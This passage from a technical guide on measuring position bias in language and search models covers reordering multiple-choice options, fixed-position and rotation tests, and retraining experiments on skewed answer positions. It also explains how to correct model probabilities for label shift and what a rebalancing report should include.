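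People should check a sample of the rearranged examples to confirm that the answers are still correct, but human scores are a poor predictor of how much a model's accuracy will drop. When Sugawara and colleagues scrambled every word of the passage for 20 questions from the reading test RACE, people judged 30% of the questions solvable, while BERT answered 75% correctly.

### Reordering multiple-choice options

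An evaluator can usually reorder the options in a multiple-choice question without changing the question, because the options don't form a continuous text. The exceptions are options like "all of the above" or "both A and C", whose meaning depends on the order.

In a fixed-position run, the evaluator moves every correct answer to the same letter, then repeats the run for each of the other letters. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) did this with the MMLU exam. Llama-30B scored 53.1% on the original version, 68.2% with every answer at A and 41.2% with every answer at D. GPT-3.5 ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C, so an evaluator could have put either model ahead by choosing the letter.

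Rotation shifts all the options one place at a time: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. Each option appears once at each letter, so a four-option question takes four runs instead of the 24 needed to cover every order. If the model sees one question at a time, sorting the rotated results by the position of the correct answer gives the same comparison as four fixed-position runs, except that the wrong options may be in a different order. Averaging over the rotations gives an equal-share score without weights or small strata. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses rotation in a benchmark about human genes, where 2,710 questions, not all of them multiple-choice, become 9,010 prompts.

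A single random shuffle takes less compute but can miss a strong preference. If the correct answers were already spread evenly over the letters, they still will be after the shuffle. A model that favours C then gains on some questions and loses on about as many others, so its accuracy barely changes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares accuracy before and after one shuffle. It also tests whether the models chose the letters equally often, which is a better check for a preference.

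Evaluators can also swap the two candidates when a language model judges which of two texts is better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. The share of pairs in which a judge picked the same slot both times, and therefore a different summary, ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge choosing at random would do this in half of the pairs, so to tell a preference from guessing, the evaluator has to count how often the repeated choice was the first slot and how often the second.

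### Fixed-position results for recent language models

Li and colleagues tested eight models on MMLU with the correct answer fixed at each of the four positions in turn. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). They either answered directly or reasoned step by step first, with or without five worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst letter, in percentage points.

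| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
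| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Reasoning before answering reduced the spread in 13 of the 16 comparisons. One exception was DeepSeek-V3.2 without examples, where the spread rose from 1.6 to 3.4. The other two were for GPT-5.2, where it stayed at 3.6 without examples and rose from 2.2 to 8.1 with them.

Li and colleagues also report that larger models have less position bias, but the table supports this mainly for the smallest model. When prompted without examples or reasoning, Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the spread of Qwen3-8B. Worked examples can also add bias if their correct answers favour certain letters, so the evaluator should vary those letters too.

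A small spread doesn't necessarily mean a weak preference. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction *t* of the questions and otherwise picks position *j* with probability $q_j$. Its accuracy with the correct answer at *j*, and its spread, are then

$$a_j = t + (1-t)\,q_j, \qquad \text{spread} = (1-t)\left(\max_j q_j - \min_j q_j\right)$$

A model's preference for certain positions affects its accuracy less when it can answer more of the questions. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) exposed this preference by giving models only the four options, without the question, for 400 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. He put the correct option in each position in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12% of the time when the correct option came first and 65% when it came last. It chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 8%. If it could answer 90% of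 an exam's questions and guessed the rest with the same preference, its accuracy would differ by only 3.7 points between the first and last positions.

Hiding the question also tests whether a model uses the content of the options. If it doesn't, $a_j$ equals $q_j$, and the four accuracies must add up to 1. Sonnet's added up to 1.43 and GPT-5.6's to 2.01, so the content of the options helped both models pick the correct one. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for any position.

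In Li and colleagues' runs, the letter and the position always change together, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first option. Zheng and colleagues separated the two for GPT-3.5. Scrambling the letters while keeping the options in order barely changed its bias, but removing the letters nearly eliminated it, so the letters seem to have been responsible. Ovcharov's results for Sonnet suggest that position was responsible instead, because the model avoided the first option about equally often whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or numbers. The cause may differ between models, although a model could also avoid the first label of any series.

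The spreads were often larger in other languages. Li and colleagues used 1,425 questions each in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish and had the models reason before answering. GPT-5.2's spread was 20.8 points in Chinese, against 3.6 in English. Qwen3-32B reached 29.5 in Arabic and Qwen3-30B 27.5 in Japanese, but DeepSeek-V4 stayed at or below 3.4 in every language. These samples are about a tenth the size of the English one and add a point or two of noise, enough to matter for DeepSeek-V4's small spreads but not for the large ones. A model with little position bias in English may therefore have much more in another language.

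Whole documents can be as easy to reorder as options. In Li and colleagues' prompts, which contained one document with the answer and 19 irrelevant ones, the average spread was 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. The largest was 9.8, for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish. Many of these spreads are small enough to be noise, but most models did best when the document with the answer came first or last. Earlier research had found the same pattern in GPT-3.5, which lost more than 20 points when that document was in the middle. The newer models may have lost less partly because a document that answers the question is easier to pick out among irrelevant ones. Search results on a single topic would be a harder test.

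## Change the training positions to see whether the preference was learned

A relocation test can show that a model does better when the answer comes early, but not why. The model may have learned the preference from skewed training examples or from ordinary text in pretraining, or its design may give early words more influence. To find out what the training examples contribute, researchers train copies of one model on datasets that differ only in where the answers appear, then score every copy on the same test questions.

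Two copies trained on opposite positions are enough for a simple estimate. For each copy, take its score on early answers minus its score on late answers. If $g_E$ is this gap for the copy trained on early answers and $g_L$ the gap for the copy trained on late ones, then

$$\text{learned part} = \frac{g_E - g_L}{2}, \qquad \text{remaining part} = \frac{g_E + g_L}{2}$$

If late answers are harder to find, both gaps grow by about the same amount and the learned part stays the same. The remaining part includes both the effect of that difficulty and any preference that both copies got from their design or pretraining.

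Such an experiment shows that training data can cause a position preference. To show that a particular published model got its preference this way, someone has to rebalance that model's own training data and retrain it, as Hofstätter and colleagues did with MS MARCO.

### Question answering with one-sided training data

In an early demonstration from 2020, Ko and colleagues trained BERT on only the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answers lie in the first sentence. Its overall F1 was 37.48, but it scored 85.81 on test questions with first-sentence answers and 12.12 on all the others.

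BERT did not show the same preference after training on the full SQuAD dataset, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence. It scored 88.68 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on the rest, so this moderate skew in the training data had no visible effect on where BERT could find answers.

Ko and colleagues then removed most of the preference without changing the examples. For each word *i* of a passage, the model gives a probability $p_i$ that the answer starts there (and, separately, that it ends there). During training, they combined this probability with the position distribution:

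$$\hat p_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{g s_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{g s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of training answers that lie in the same-numbered sentence as word *i*, so in the single-position set it is 1 for every word of the first sentence and 0 for all other words. The network learns to set a positive weight *g* for each example. Training adjusts the model to make $\hat p$ accurate, but at test time the model uses *p* alone.

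Suppose a passage has 100 words, 20 of them in the first sentence, and an untrained model gives every word a probability of 1%, so the first sentence gets 20% in total. The formula raises this to 40% if *g* is 1, and to 99.8% if *g* is 7.42, its average during BERT's training. With the larger weight, the position term already puts nearly all the probability on the right sentence, so the model gains almost nothing by learning to favour that sentence. The model still has to learn which words in the sentence answer the question.

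BERT's F1 was 42.24 with *g* fixed at 1 and 81.64 with the learned weight. A weight this strong has nearly the same effect as hiding everything after the first sentence during training, and cutting that text from every training passage gave an F1 of 81.18.

The correction recovered less on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles. With 17,000 first-sentence answers as training data, it raised F1 from 27.99 to 44.50, far below the 69.94 from the full training data. On the full SQuAD training set, it barely changed F1 (88.63 before, 88.44 after), as expected if BERT had no position preference there to remove.

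Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT separately on two sets of SQuAD examples, grouped by the answer's position relative to the nearest word that the passage shares with the question. One set contained the 33,256 examples where the answer comes after that word, and the other contained the 25,191 where it comes before. The table shows F1 on test questions where the answer is directly beside the shared word.

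| Training examples | Answer just after the shared word | Answer just before it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.25 | 92.49 |
| Answer after the shared word | 88.38 | 71.62 |
| Answer before the shared word | 74.08 | 90.28 |

The two gaps are 16.8 and −16.2 points, so the learned part is 16.5 points and the remaining part is only 0.3. Each model did worse on the side it hadn't seen, but much less badly than BERT did outside the first sentence. One likely reason is that a passage often shares several words with the question, so "just after a shared word" describes many places.

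Shinoda and colleagues also tried corrections of the same kind. In the best version for unseen positions, the position term came from a model whose only input was which passage words also occur in the question. For the model trained on answers after the shared word, this correction raised F1 on answers just before that word from 71.62 to 82.66, but lowered F1 on answers just after it from 88.38 to 86.25. A cruder version, with a hand-written position rule and no learned weight, lowered F1 on answers just before the word from 71.62 to 25.23. A correction can therefore do more damage than the skew, which is a reason to check the score at every position.

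### Eight search models and four training sets

Yu and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on search. They took eight pretrained models with 110 million to 1.1 billion parameters and trained four versions of each: one on queries about the beginnings of Wikipedia articles, one on the middles, one on the ends, and one on an equal mix of all three. The models include encoders such as BERT, which read a text in both directions, and decoders such as GPT-2, which read from left to right. One, TinyLlama-NoPE, does not explicitly encode position.

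Each training set has about 40,940 queries, a fifth of them from each of five ranges of article length. Differences in the amount of data or in document length therefore can't explain the results. Each model also kept the same settings across its four training runs.

On SQuAD-PosQ, the SQuAD questions sorted by where the answer starts, Qwen3-0.6B's preference reversed when the training positions changed. When the answer started in the first 100 characters, the beginning-trained copy scored 0.672 and the end-trained copy 0.415. When the answer started after character 500, they scored 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. The learned part is 0.276 and the remaining part −0.011, so nearly all of the difference between early and late answers followed the training data. All eight models did best near the positions they had trained on.

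Since these models compress each document into a single vector, one trained only on queries about beginnings can do well by encoding mostly the beginning. To see whether this happened, Yu and colleagues deleted one third of a document at a time and measured how much the vector changed. Before search training, deleting the beginning changed Qwen3-0.6B's vector by 0.014 and deleting the end changed it by 0.102. After training on queries about beginnings, deleting the beginning changed it by 0.257 and deleting the end changed it by 0.029.

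The balanced copy's position sensitivity index (the share of its best score that a model loses at its worst position) was 56% to 87% lower than that of the worst of the three skewed copies. The beginning-trained copy is a more realistic comparison, because real search data usually favour beginnings. Compared with that copy, the index was 52% to 86% lower in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and test collection. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B on *PosIR*, it was only 23% lower (0.261 versus 0.341).

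The preference also affects systems that use the search results. Yu and colleagues had a larger language model, Qwen3-8B, answer SQuAD questions from the passage that Qwen3-0.6B ranked first. With the beginning-trained copy, F1 fell from 52.3 for the earliest answers to 28.9 for the latest. With the balanced copy, it fell only from 47.5 to 45.4.

### Is it the position or the content?

The beginning of an encyclopedia article differs from its end in content as well as position, so a model trained on beginnings might have learned to look for definitions and dates rather than for early text. Yu and colleagues first checked this by cutting *PosIR* documents into five equal parts and reversing the order of the parts. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-0.6B.

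| Training queries | Early evidence, original order | Same evidence, now late | Late evidence, original order | Same evidence, now early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginnings | 0.475 | 0.353 | 0.352 | 0.589 |
| Ends | 0.254 | 0.680 | 0.502 | 0.450 |
| Equal mix | 0.409 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.620 |

On queries with early evidence, the beginning-trained copy leads the end-trained one by 0.22. After the reversal, it trails by 0.33 on the same queries, so the copies respond to the evidence's current position rather than its original one. However, the balanced copy in the bottom row improved by at least 0.15 whichever way the evidence moved, which a change of position can't explain. Something else about the reversed test probably made it easier, so it is safer to compare copies within a column than across columns.

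In a second check, Yu and colleagues moved only the evidence. They put the third of the article that answers the query at the beginning, middle or end, and kept the other two thirds around it. Average scores for ModernBERT-base trained on beginnings differed by up to 37.7 points (on a scale of 100) across placements, compared with 0.7 for the balanced copy.

They also compared the effects of the evidence's current position and the third it originally came from. Current position accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation in average scores for the skewed copies of two models, but at most 2% for the balanced copies. The original third still accounted for 28% of the variation for the beginning-trained Qwen3-0.6B, so that copy had probably also learned something about the content of openings.

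Finally, the researchers trained BERT with its position inputs set to zero. The scores of the beginning-trained and end-trained copies no longer fell or rose steadily with the answer's position. Search still worked, with average scores between 0.39 and 0.47. BERT therefore needs position information to develop the preference, but can do much of the task without it.

### How a skewed benchmark changes the ranking of models

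The most worrying results for benchmark users come from FEVER, HotpotQA and SciFact, three standard search collections that don't control where the evidence lies. Averaged over the eight models and the three collections, Yu and colleagues' beginning-trained copies scored 0.393, the balanced ones 0.345, the middle-trained ones 0.241 and the end-trained ones 0.220. The beginning-trained copies had the highest average because they beat the balanced ones on FEVER and HotpotQA, where the evidence tends to come early, but they scored lower than the balanced ones on SciFact.

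Seven of the eight models scored higher on average after training on beginnings than after balanced training. But on SQuAD-PosQ, where every range of positions counts equally, all eight scored higher after balanced training, averaging 0.496 compared with 0.422 after training on beginnings.

The skew can put a smaller, less robust model ahead of a larger one. The beginning-trained ModernBERT-base, with 149 million parameters, averaged 0.476 on the three standard collections, higher than the 0.449 of the balanced ModernBERT-large, with 395 million. On SQuAD-PosQ, the larger model scored 0.557 to the smaller one's 0.466 and was less sensitive to position, with an index of 0.082 compared with 0.433. Choosing by the standard results would mean picking the model that often misses evidence later in a text.

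The stratum scores show how much skew it takes to reverse a ranking. Suppose the skewed model leads by *u* on early evidence and the balanced model leads by *v* on the rest. The skewed model ranks higher once the share of early evidence exceeds

$$x^* = \frac{v}{u+v}$$

On FineWeb-PosQ, the web passages sorted by thirds, ModernBERT-base averaged a *u* of 0.131 and a *v* of 0.183 over three redraws of the training data. The beginning-trained copy therefore does better if more than 58% of the queries are about the first third and the rest are split equally between the other two. For Qwen3-0.6B, 40% is enough, which is slightly above the 33% of an even split.

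Position may not explain the whole advantage on FEVER and HotpotQA. Both collections draw their documents from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, so the beginning-trained copies had also been trained on similar content. But Hofstätter and colleagues found a similar reversal with MS MARCO, where people chose the answers. Their ranker that encodes queries and passages separately scored 0.373 on the original test set after ordinary training and 0.362 after balanced training. On the balanced test set, it scored 0.329 and 0.364 respectively.

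Most search benchmarks make such a reversal hard to detect. According to *PosIR*, widely used collections such as MMTEB and BEIR label a whole document as relevant without recording where the evidence is. An evaluator has to locate the evidence before sorting by position, and some collections' annotations don't make that possible.

### Preferences that balanced data can leave behind

Some models keep a position preference from before search training. Yu and colleagues also moved the evidence to ten places within MS MARCO documents and measured how closely each document's vector matched the query's. For GPT-2-medium, the match was closest when the evidence was in the last of these places, whether its training documents had the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. Its search rankings still favored the position used in training, so the older preference was weaker than the new one but hadn't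 disappeared.

Some of these tendencies may come from the models' design. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small language models from scratch to repeat lists of 64 items in any order, which makes every position equally important. The left-to-right models still began with the first items, while T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, was about equally likely to begin anywhere. The GPT-2 and Llama models recalled nearly every item, so they favored a particular order but lost little accuracy. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the middle of a long text has less influence in left-to-right models even before training. In its measurements of Qwen2-0.5B, the first 100 training steps deepened this dip in influence. The paper leaves open whether special training could remove the dip.

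The wrong answers can also teach a preference, even if the right ones are evenly spread. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, derive how this happens when a language model reads 20 documents and only one contains the answer. If $r_j$ is the probability that an ideal reader gives to the document in place *j*, then

$$\log r_j = \log \pi_j + \log \frac{F_1(x_j)}{F_{0,j}(x_j)} + \text{constant}$$

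where $\pi_j$ is the share of training answers in place *j*, $F_1(x)$ is how often an answer document looks like *x*, and $F_{0,j}(x)$ is how often a wrong document in place *j* does. Search engines put the most convincing documents first. Suppose half of all answer documents look as convincing as *x*, but so do 20% of the wrong documents in first place and only 5% of those in last place. The ratio is then 2.5 in first place and 10 in last place, so the reader should give the same document four times as much weight at the end.

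Ma and colleagues confirmed this by training Vicuna-7B on the same questions with the wrong documents either in search order or shuffled. With search order, accuracy was 53.3% when the answer document came first and 67.5% when it came last. With shuffling, the figures were 62.2% and 65.3%. Anyone building a balanced training set of this kind should therefore shuffle the wrong documents as well.

Ma and colleagues' full method shuffles the documents and trains the model to repeat the answer it gives when it sees only the right document. This raised both average and worst-position accuracy in six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Vicuna-7B was still more accurate when the right document came last (73.9%) than when it came first (58.4%). They attribute this to the base model, which uses text less well the further the text is from the question.

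Yu and colleagues' results have a narrower limitation, which is that the style of their machine-written training queries could vary with position. A test on 66,639 Korean questions written by people was reassuring, because copies of Qwen3-0.6B whose only search training was on the English queries kept their preferences. From the earliest answers in the text to the latest, the score of the copy trained on beginnings fell from 0.639 to 0.300, while the score of the copy trained on ends rose from 0.351 to 0.604.

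Model size is a harder limit to overcome. Yu and colleagues' largest model has 1.1 billion parameters, and they varied only the last stage of training. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model the size of DeepSeek-V4 or GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues found mostly small differences between answer positions when models of that size reasoned in English, but larger ones in some other languages. Testing whether those differences come from the pretraining data would require repeating the pretraining with different data, which only a few companies could afford.

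## Decide what a drop in score shows

Favouring the dominant position may be the best policy for the data a model was trained on. Even a predictor that uses its evidence as well as possible can lose accuracy on a balanced set, so a drop alone doesn't show that a model reads badly. The probabilities behind the model's answers can show whether it had evidence from the text that its answers didn't reflect.

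### Is position a fair clue?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that readers need default assumptions because texts leave so much unsaid. If you ask someone who the US president is, without further context, they will name the current one. That default is wrong if the question concerns 2019, but a reader without defaults would understand very little. By the same reasoning, if a document leaves it unclear which of two clauses caused an emotion, the clause nearer to the emotion is usually the better guess. Using this default does little to raise a model's score on a balanced set.

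Their argument is stronger against balancing training data than against balancing test data. They worry that models trained on balanced data will never learn useful defaults, and they show that balancing every combination of features would leave nothing to learn. Balancing the positions in a test set removes the benefit of one clue but does not change what a trained model has learned.

But people usually read a benchmark score as a measure of skill at the task. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use the term construct validity for how well a score supports claims about the ability being tested, and they recommend controlling for anything unrelated that affects the score. People take a high score on the ECE benchmark to mean that a model can work out what caused an emotion, which is a different ability from marking the previous clause by default.

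Whether position is a fair clue also depends on where people will use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none in deployment. By this definition, position is a fair clue when people use the model on more news from the same site, but spurious when they use it on a collection where causes are spread evenly across positions.

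### A two-position example

Suppose the answer is at position A in 80% of examples and at B in the other 20%, and the text points to the right position 70% of the time, wherever the answer is. When the text points to B, there are two possibilities:

- The answer is at A and the text is misleading: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- The answer is at B and the text is right: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

A is still more likely, so the optimal predictor always answers A. It scores 0.80 on the original data and 0.50 on balanced data, while following the text would score 0.70 on both.

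If the text is right 90% of the time, the two products become 0.08 and 0.18. The optimal predictor now follows the text and scores 0.90 on both datasets.

| Text evidence | Optimal policy on the original data | Original score | Balanced score | Balanced score if it followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always answer A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right 70% of the time | Always answer A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
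| Right 90% of the time | Follow the text | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Right 90% of the time in half the examples, 60% in the rest | Follow the text only in the first half | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The predictors in the first two rows give identical answers, but only one has useful text evidence. A drop therefore measures how a predictor weighs position against text, not its reading ability. The drop can also exaggerate small differences in reading ability. Here, it is 30 points when the text evidence is right 79% of the time and zero when the evidence is right 81% of the time. Real models probably resemble the last row, where the text is clearer in some examples than in others.

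This defence works only for a model with a limited ability to read the text. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) points out that if the text fully determines the answer, the best predictor for one mixture is the best for every mixture. The ECE benchmark nearly meets this condition, since its two annotators agreed almost perfectly after reading the documents. A model that reads very well should therefore lose little when the positions are balanced. A model that loses a lot doesn't read that well, though it may have weighed its limited evidence sensibly.

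Trained networks often rely on a clue more than its reliability justifies. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured how much more networks rely on a shortcut than an optimal classifier would. They generated data with two clues to the label. One was right 90% of the time, and the other was less reliable but easier to extract, for example because it had a larger scale in the input. When the less reliable clue was easy enough to extract, networks could rely on it more than on the better one. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and relatively small in linear models. Many emotion cause networks receive the distance from the emotion clause as a direct input, which is about as easy to extract as a clue can be. It is therefore plausible that those networks rely too much on position, although Hermann and colleagues worked with synthetic data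 and images, not text.

Overusing position can lower the original score as well. If the text points to the right answer 90% of the time but a model behaves as if A held 95% of the answers, it will always answer A. It then scores 0.80 on the original dataset and 0.50 on the rebalanced one, when it could have scored 0.90 on both. The evaluator can check for this by multiplying the model's probabilities by a fixed factor for each position, choosing the factors on one part of the original data and scoring the result on another. If the original score rises, the model was giving some positions the wrong weight.

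### Correct the model's probabilities

Prior correction replaces the position shares that a model learned with those of the target mixture, without retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' theorem. If $P(k \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to position *k* after processing text *x*, the corrected probability is

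$$\tilde P(k \mid x) = \frac{\dfrac{q_k}{p_k}\,P(k \mid x)}{\sum_j \dfrac{q_j}{p_j}\,P(j \mid x)}$$

The ratio $q_k/p_k$ is also the weight that reweighting gives each example. Here it multiplies the model's probabilities, so it can change the model's answers.

In the example with 70% text evidence, the predictor gives A a probability of 0.63 when the text points to B. Balancing the positions multiplies A's probability by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B's by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5:

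$$0.632 \times 0.625 = 0.395, \qquad 0.368 \times 2.5 = 0.921$$

After renormalising, A has 0.30 and B has 0.70. The predictor now follows the text and scores 0.70 on balanced data, so the drop from the original 0.80 shrinks from 30 points to 10. The remaining 10 points came from knowing the skew, and no predictor with the same text evidence could recover them. A model with no text evidence gives A 0.8 and B 0.2 every time. Correction changes both to 0.5, and its score stays at 0.50.

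The calculation is the same with more positions. Suppose a model for the ECE benchmark assigns probabilities of 60% to −1, 25% to −2, 10% to 0 and 5% to +1. With the equal-share weights for these positions (0.43, 2.82, 1.00 and 3.17), the corrected probabilities are about 21%, 58%, 8% and 13%, so the answer changes from −1 to −2.

The evaluator has to correct only the model trained on the original data. A model retrained on a balanced set may already have learned the new shares, so correcting it again would distort its answers. The correction also needs probabilities for every document, so the evaluator cannot apply it to Ding and Kejriwal's published precision, recall and F1. If a network scores each clause separately, the evaluator must first convert those scores into one set of probabilities that adds up to 1.

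Saerens and colleagues tested the formula in the opposite direction, from balanced training data to skewed test data. They trained small neural networks on three medical datasets with 50 cases of each class, then tested them on data with a 20/80 split.

| Dataset | Accuracy before correction | After correction with the true shares |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4% | 78.3% |
| Liver disorders | 68.0% | 79.1% |
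| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 92.6% |

The gains on the first two datasets are large, but always choosing the more common class would have scored 80% on all three. Accurate probabilities would have given at least that score, so the networks' probabilities were probably still quite inaccurate after correction.

The correction can turn small errors in the probabilities into large ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that with two classes, the correction leaves the error in log-odds the same size but can increase or reduce the error in probability. Suppose the right probability for A is 0.95 and the model gives 0.98. Balancing an 80/20 skew divides the odds by four, which changes these values to 0.83 and 0.92 and increases the error from 3 points to about 10.

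*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating before anyone corrects them. Calibration adjusts the probabilities so that, for instance, answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. As a quick check, the model's average probability for each position over the original data should match the share of answers at that position.

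If the model's preference doesn't match the benchmark's shares, dividing by those shares corrects for the wrong preference. For example, if the text is right 70% of the time, as before, but the model behaves as if A held 95% of the answers, it gives A a probability of 0.89 when the text points to B. Correcting for an 80% share lowers this only to 0.67. The model still always answers A after the correction, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing from the text.

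For a language model that never trained on the benchmark, there is no reason to expect its preference to match the benchmark's shares. Zheng and colleagues therefore estimate the preference directly, with a method they call PriDe:

1. Take a small sample of the multiple-choice questions, such as 5%, and rotate the options.
2. For each letter, average the logarithms of the model's probabilities over the rotations. Every option has contributed once to every letter, so differences between the letters reflect the model's preference.
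3. Convert these averages back into probabilities and average them over the sample.
4. On the remaining questions, divide the model's probability for each letter by the estimated preference and renormalise.

With four options, this takes about 1.15 runs per question, compared with four for rotating the options in every question. The estimates changed little when the sample grew from 2% to 20% of the questions. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, typically to the model's original second choice. GPT-3.5 didn't provide probabilities, so Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question to estimate them.

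PriDe doesn't transfer directly to the ECE benchmark, because rotating the clauses of a story would damage the text.

### When the correction is valid

The formula assumes that the texts found at each position stay the same and only the shares of the positions change. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this label shift and illustrate it with pneumonia. During an outbreak more patients have the disease, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

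Random subsampling within each position and weighting both satisfy this assumption by design, except for documents with answers at several positions, which the evaluator can set aside. The assumption may fail if someone writes new examples for the rare positions or moves clauses within a story. It may also fail for a new source, because a different genre can change both the wording and the position of causes. Lipton and colleagues warn that label shift doesn't hold when an unobserved variable affects both.

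The same correction still works after some changes in the text. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) calls the label-shift assumption restrictive and allows the frequency of each kind of text to change by a common factor at every position. That factor cancels when the probabilities are renormalised. For example, a new source could contain twice as many football reports, as long as they doubled at every position.

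Other changes make the correction harmful. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) distinguishes label shift from covariate shift, in which the mix of texts changes but the right answer for a given text does not. If a new source uses "because of" more often, more causes will fall in the emotion clause, but the location of the cause in any given sentence does not change. The model's original probabilities remain correct, and adjusting them for the new shares would count the change twice.

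Lipton and colleagues propose a test for a new source. The evaluator weights the original documents by $q_k/p_k$ and compares them with the new ones. If only the shares have changed, the two collections should look alike. The evaluator can also estimate the new shares without labelling any positions. Suppose a model finds 70% of the answers at A and 70% of those at B, and it marks A in 42% of the new documents. Then

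$$0.7\,q_A + 0.3\,(1 - q_A) = 0.42, \qquad q_A = 0.30$$

This method works only if the model's answers depend on where the correct answer is. If a model always answers A, its answers can't be used to estimate the new shares, although Lipton and colleagues suggest that its probabilities may still be useful. The estimates can be rough. In Saerens and colleagues' medical data, where the true share was 20%, this method gave estimates between 21.5% and 31.3%, and their own iterative method gave estimates between 18.0% and 24.8%. Labelling a sample is safer when practical.

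Even a valid correction removes only the overall position preference. A model might have learned that the cause is usually at −1 when the emotion clause contains "made", and the correction would leave that pattern in place. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the label shares depend on another feature *z*, which here could be whether a word like "made" is present. The weights then become $q(k \mid z)/p(k \mid z)$, so the evaluator calculates the position shares separately for documents with and without the word. If the score recovers under the ordinary correction but not under this one, much of the model's apparent knowledge of the text was probably knowledge of stock phrases.

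### Match the result to the next test

| Result | What it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The model drops by as much as the position-only baseline, with no lead on either mixture | The answers show no use of the text, but the probabilities might | Apply prior correction to the original model |
| The model drops by as much as the baseline but keeps a clear lead | The model uses the text as well as position, as the emotion cause networks did | Score each stratum, then apply prior correction |
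| Models that never trained on the benchmark also drop | The remaining examples are harder, or the models share a preference from ordinary text | Run a relocation test |
| The drop shrinks or vanishes after prior correction | The model had text evidence that position outweighed | Correct separately for stock phrases |
| The drop remains after prior correction | The model has little text evidence at rare positions, or its probabilities are unreliable | Calibrate, or estimate the model's own preference, and repeat |
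| The score drops only after retraining | The smaller training set may be responsible | Retrain on a random sample of the same size with the original skew |
| There is no drop, but the intervals are wide | Very little | Pool the folds or label more examples at rare positions |
| There is no drop, and the intervals are narrow | The skew doesn't inflate the score, but the model may still have a preference | Put the correct answer at each position in turn |

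More than one row can apply, as with the losses that Wu and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 and the fine-tuned models.

The evaluator should decide in advance how large a drop would matter, and report that there was no such drop only if the whole interval around the measured drop lies below that size. If the measured drop is 1 point ± 6, for example, the true drop could be as large as 7 points.

The case in the last row is common with multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where, according to Li and colleagues, the correct answers are already spread evenly over the letters. Counting how often the model chooses each letter is an easy first check, but the evaluator has to compare the counts with the answer key.

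In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system got 42 of 50 questions right and chose D 22 times, which the paper describes as about twice the rate expected by chance. After the researchers reordered the options and took a majority vote, the system got 46 right and still chose D 20 times. Only four of its answers were wrong, so D must have been the right answer to at least 16 questions, and the system had originally chosen D at most six times too often. All four answers that changed went from wrong to right, but four flips of a fair coin would all land the same way one time in eight.

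### What to report

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the practice is clearly rare. A report on a rebalancing experiment should include:

- The definition of the position variable, the number of examples in each stratum, and the rule for examples with several answers.
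- The score in each stratum, the scores on both mixtures and the drop, each with a 95% interval. The interval for the drop has to allow for the examples that the two scores share.
- The constant guess's score on both mixtures, with the guess chosen from the training data alone.
- The data on which each model trained, the number of training examples, and whether anyone retrained the model between the two scores.
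- The target mixture, the reason for choosing it, and whether the evaluator fixed it before seeing any scores.
- The number of training seeds and the number of random subsamples, with the spread across each reported separately.
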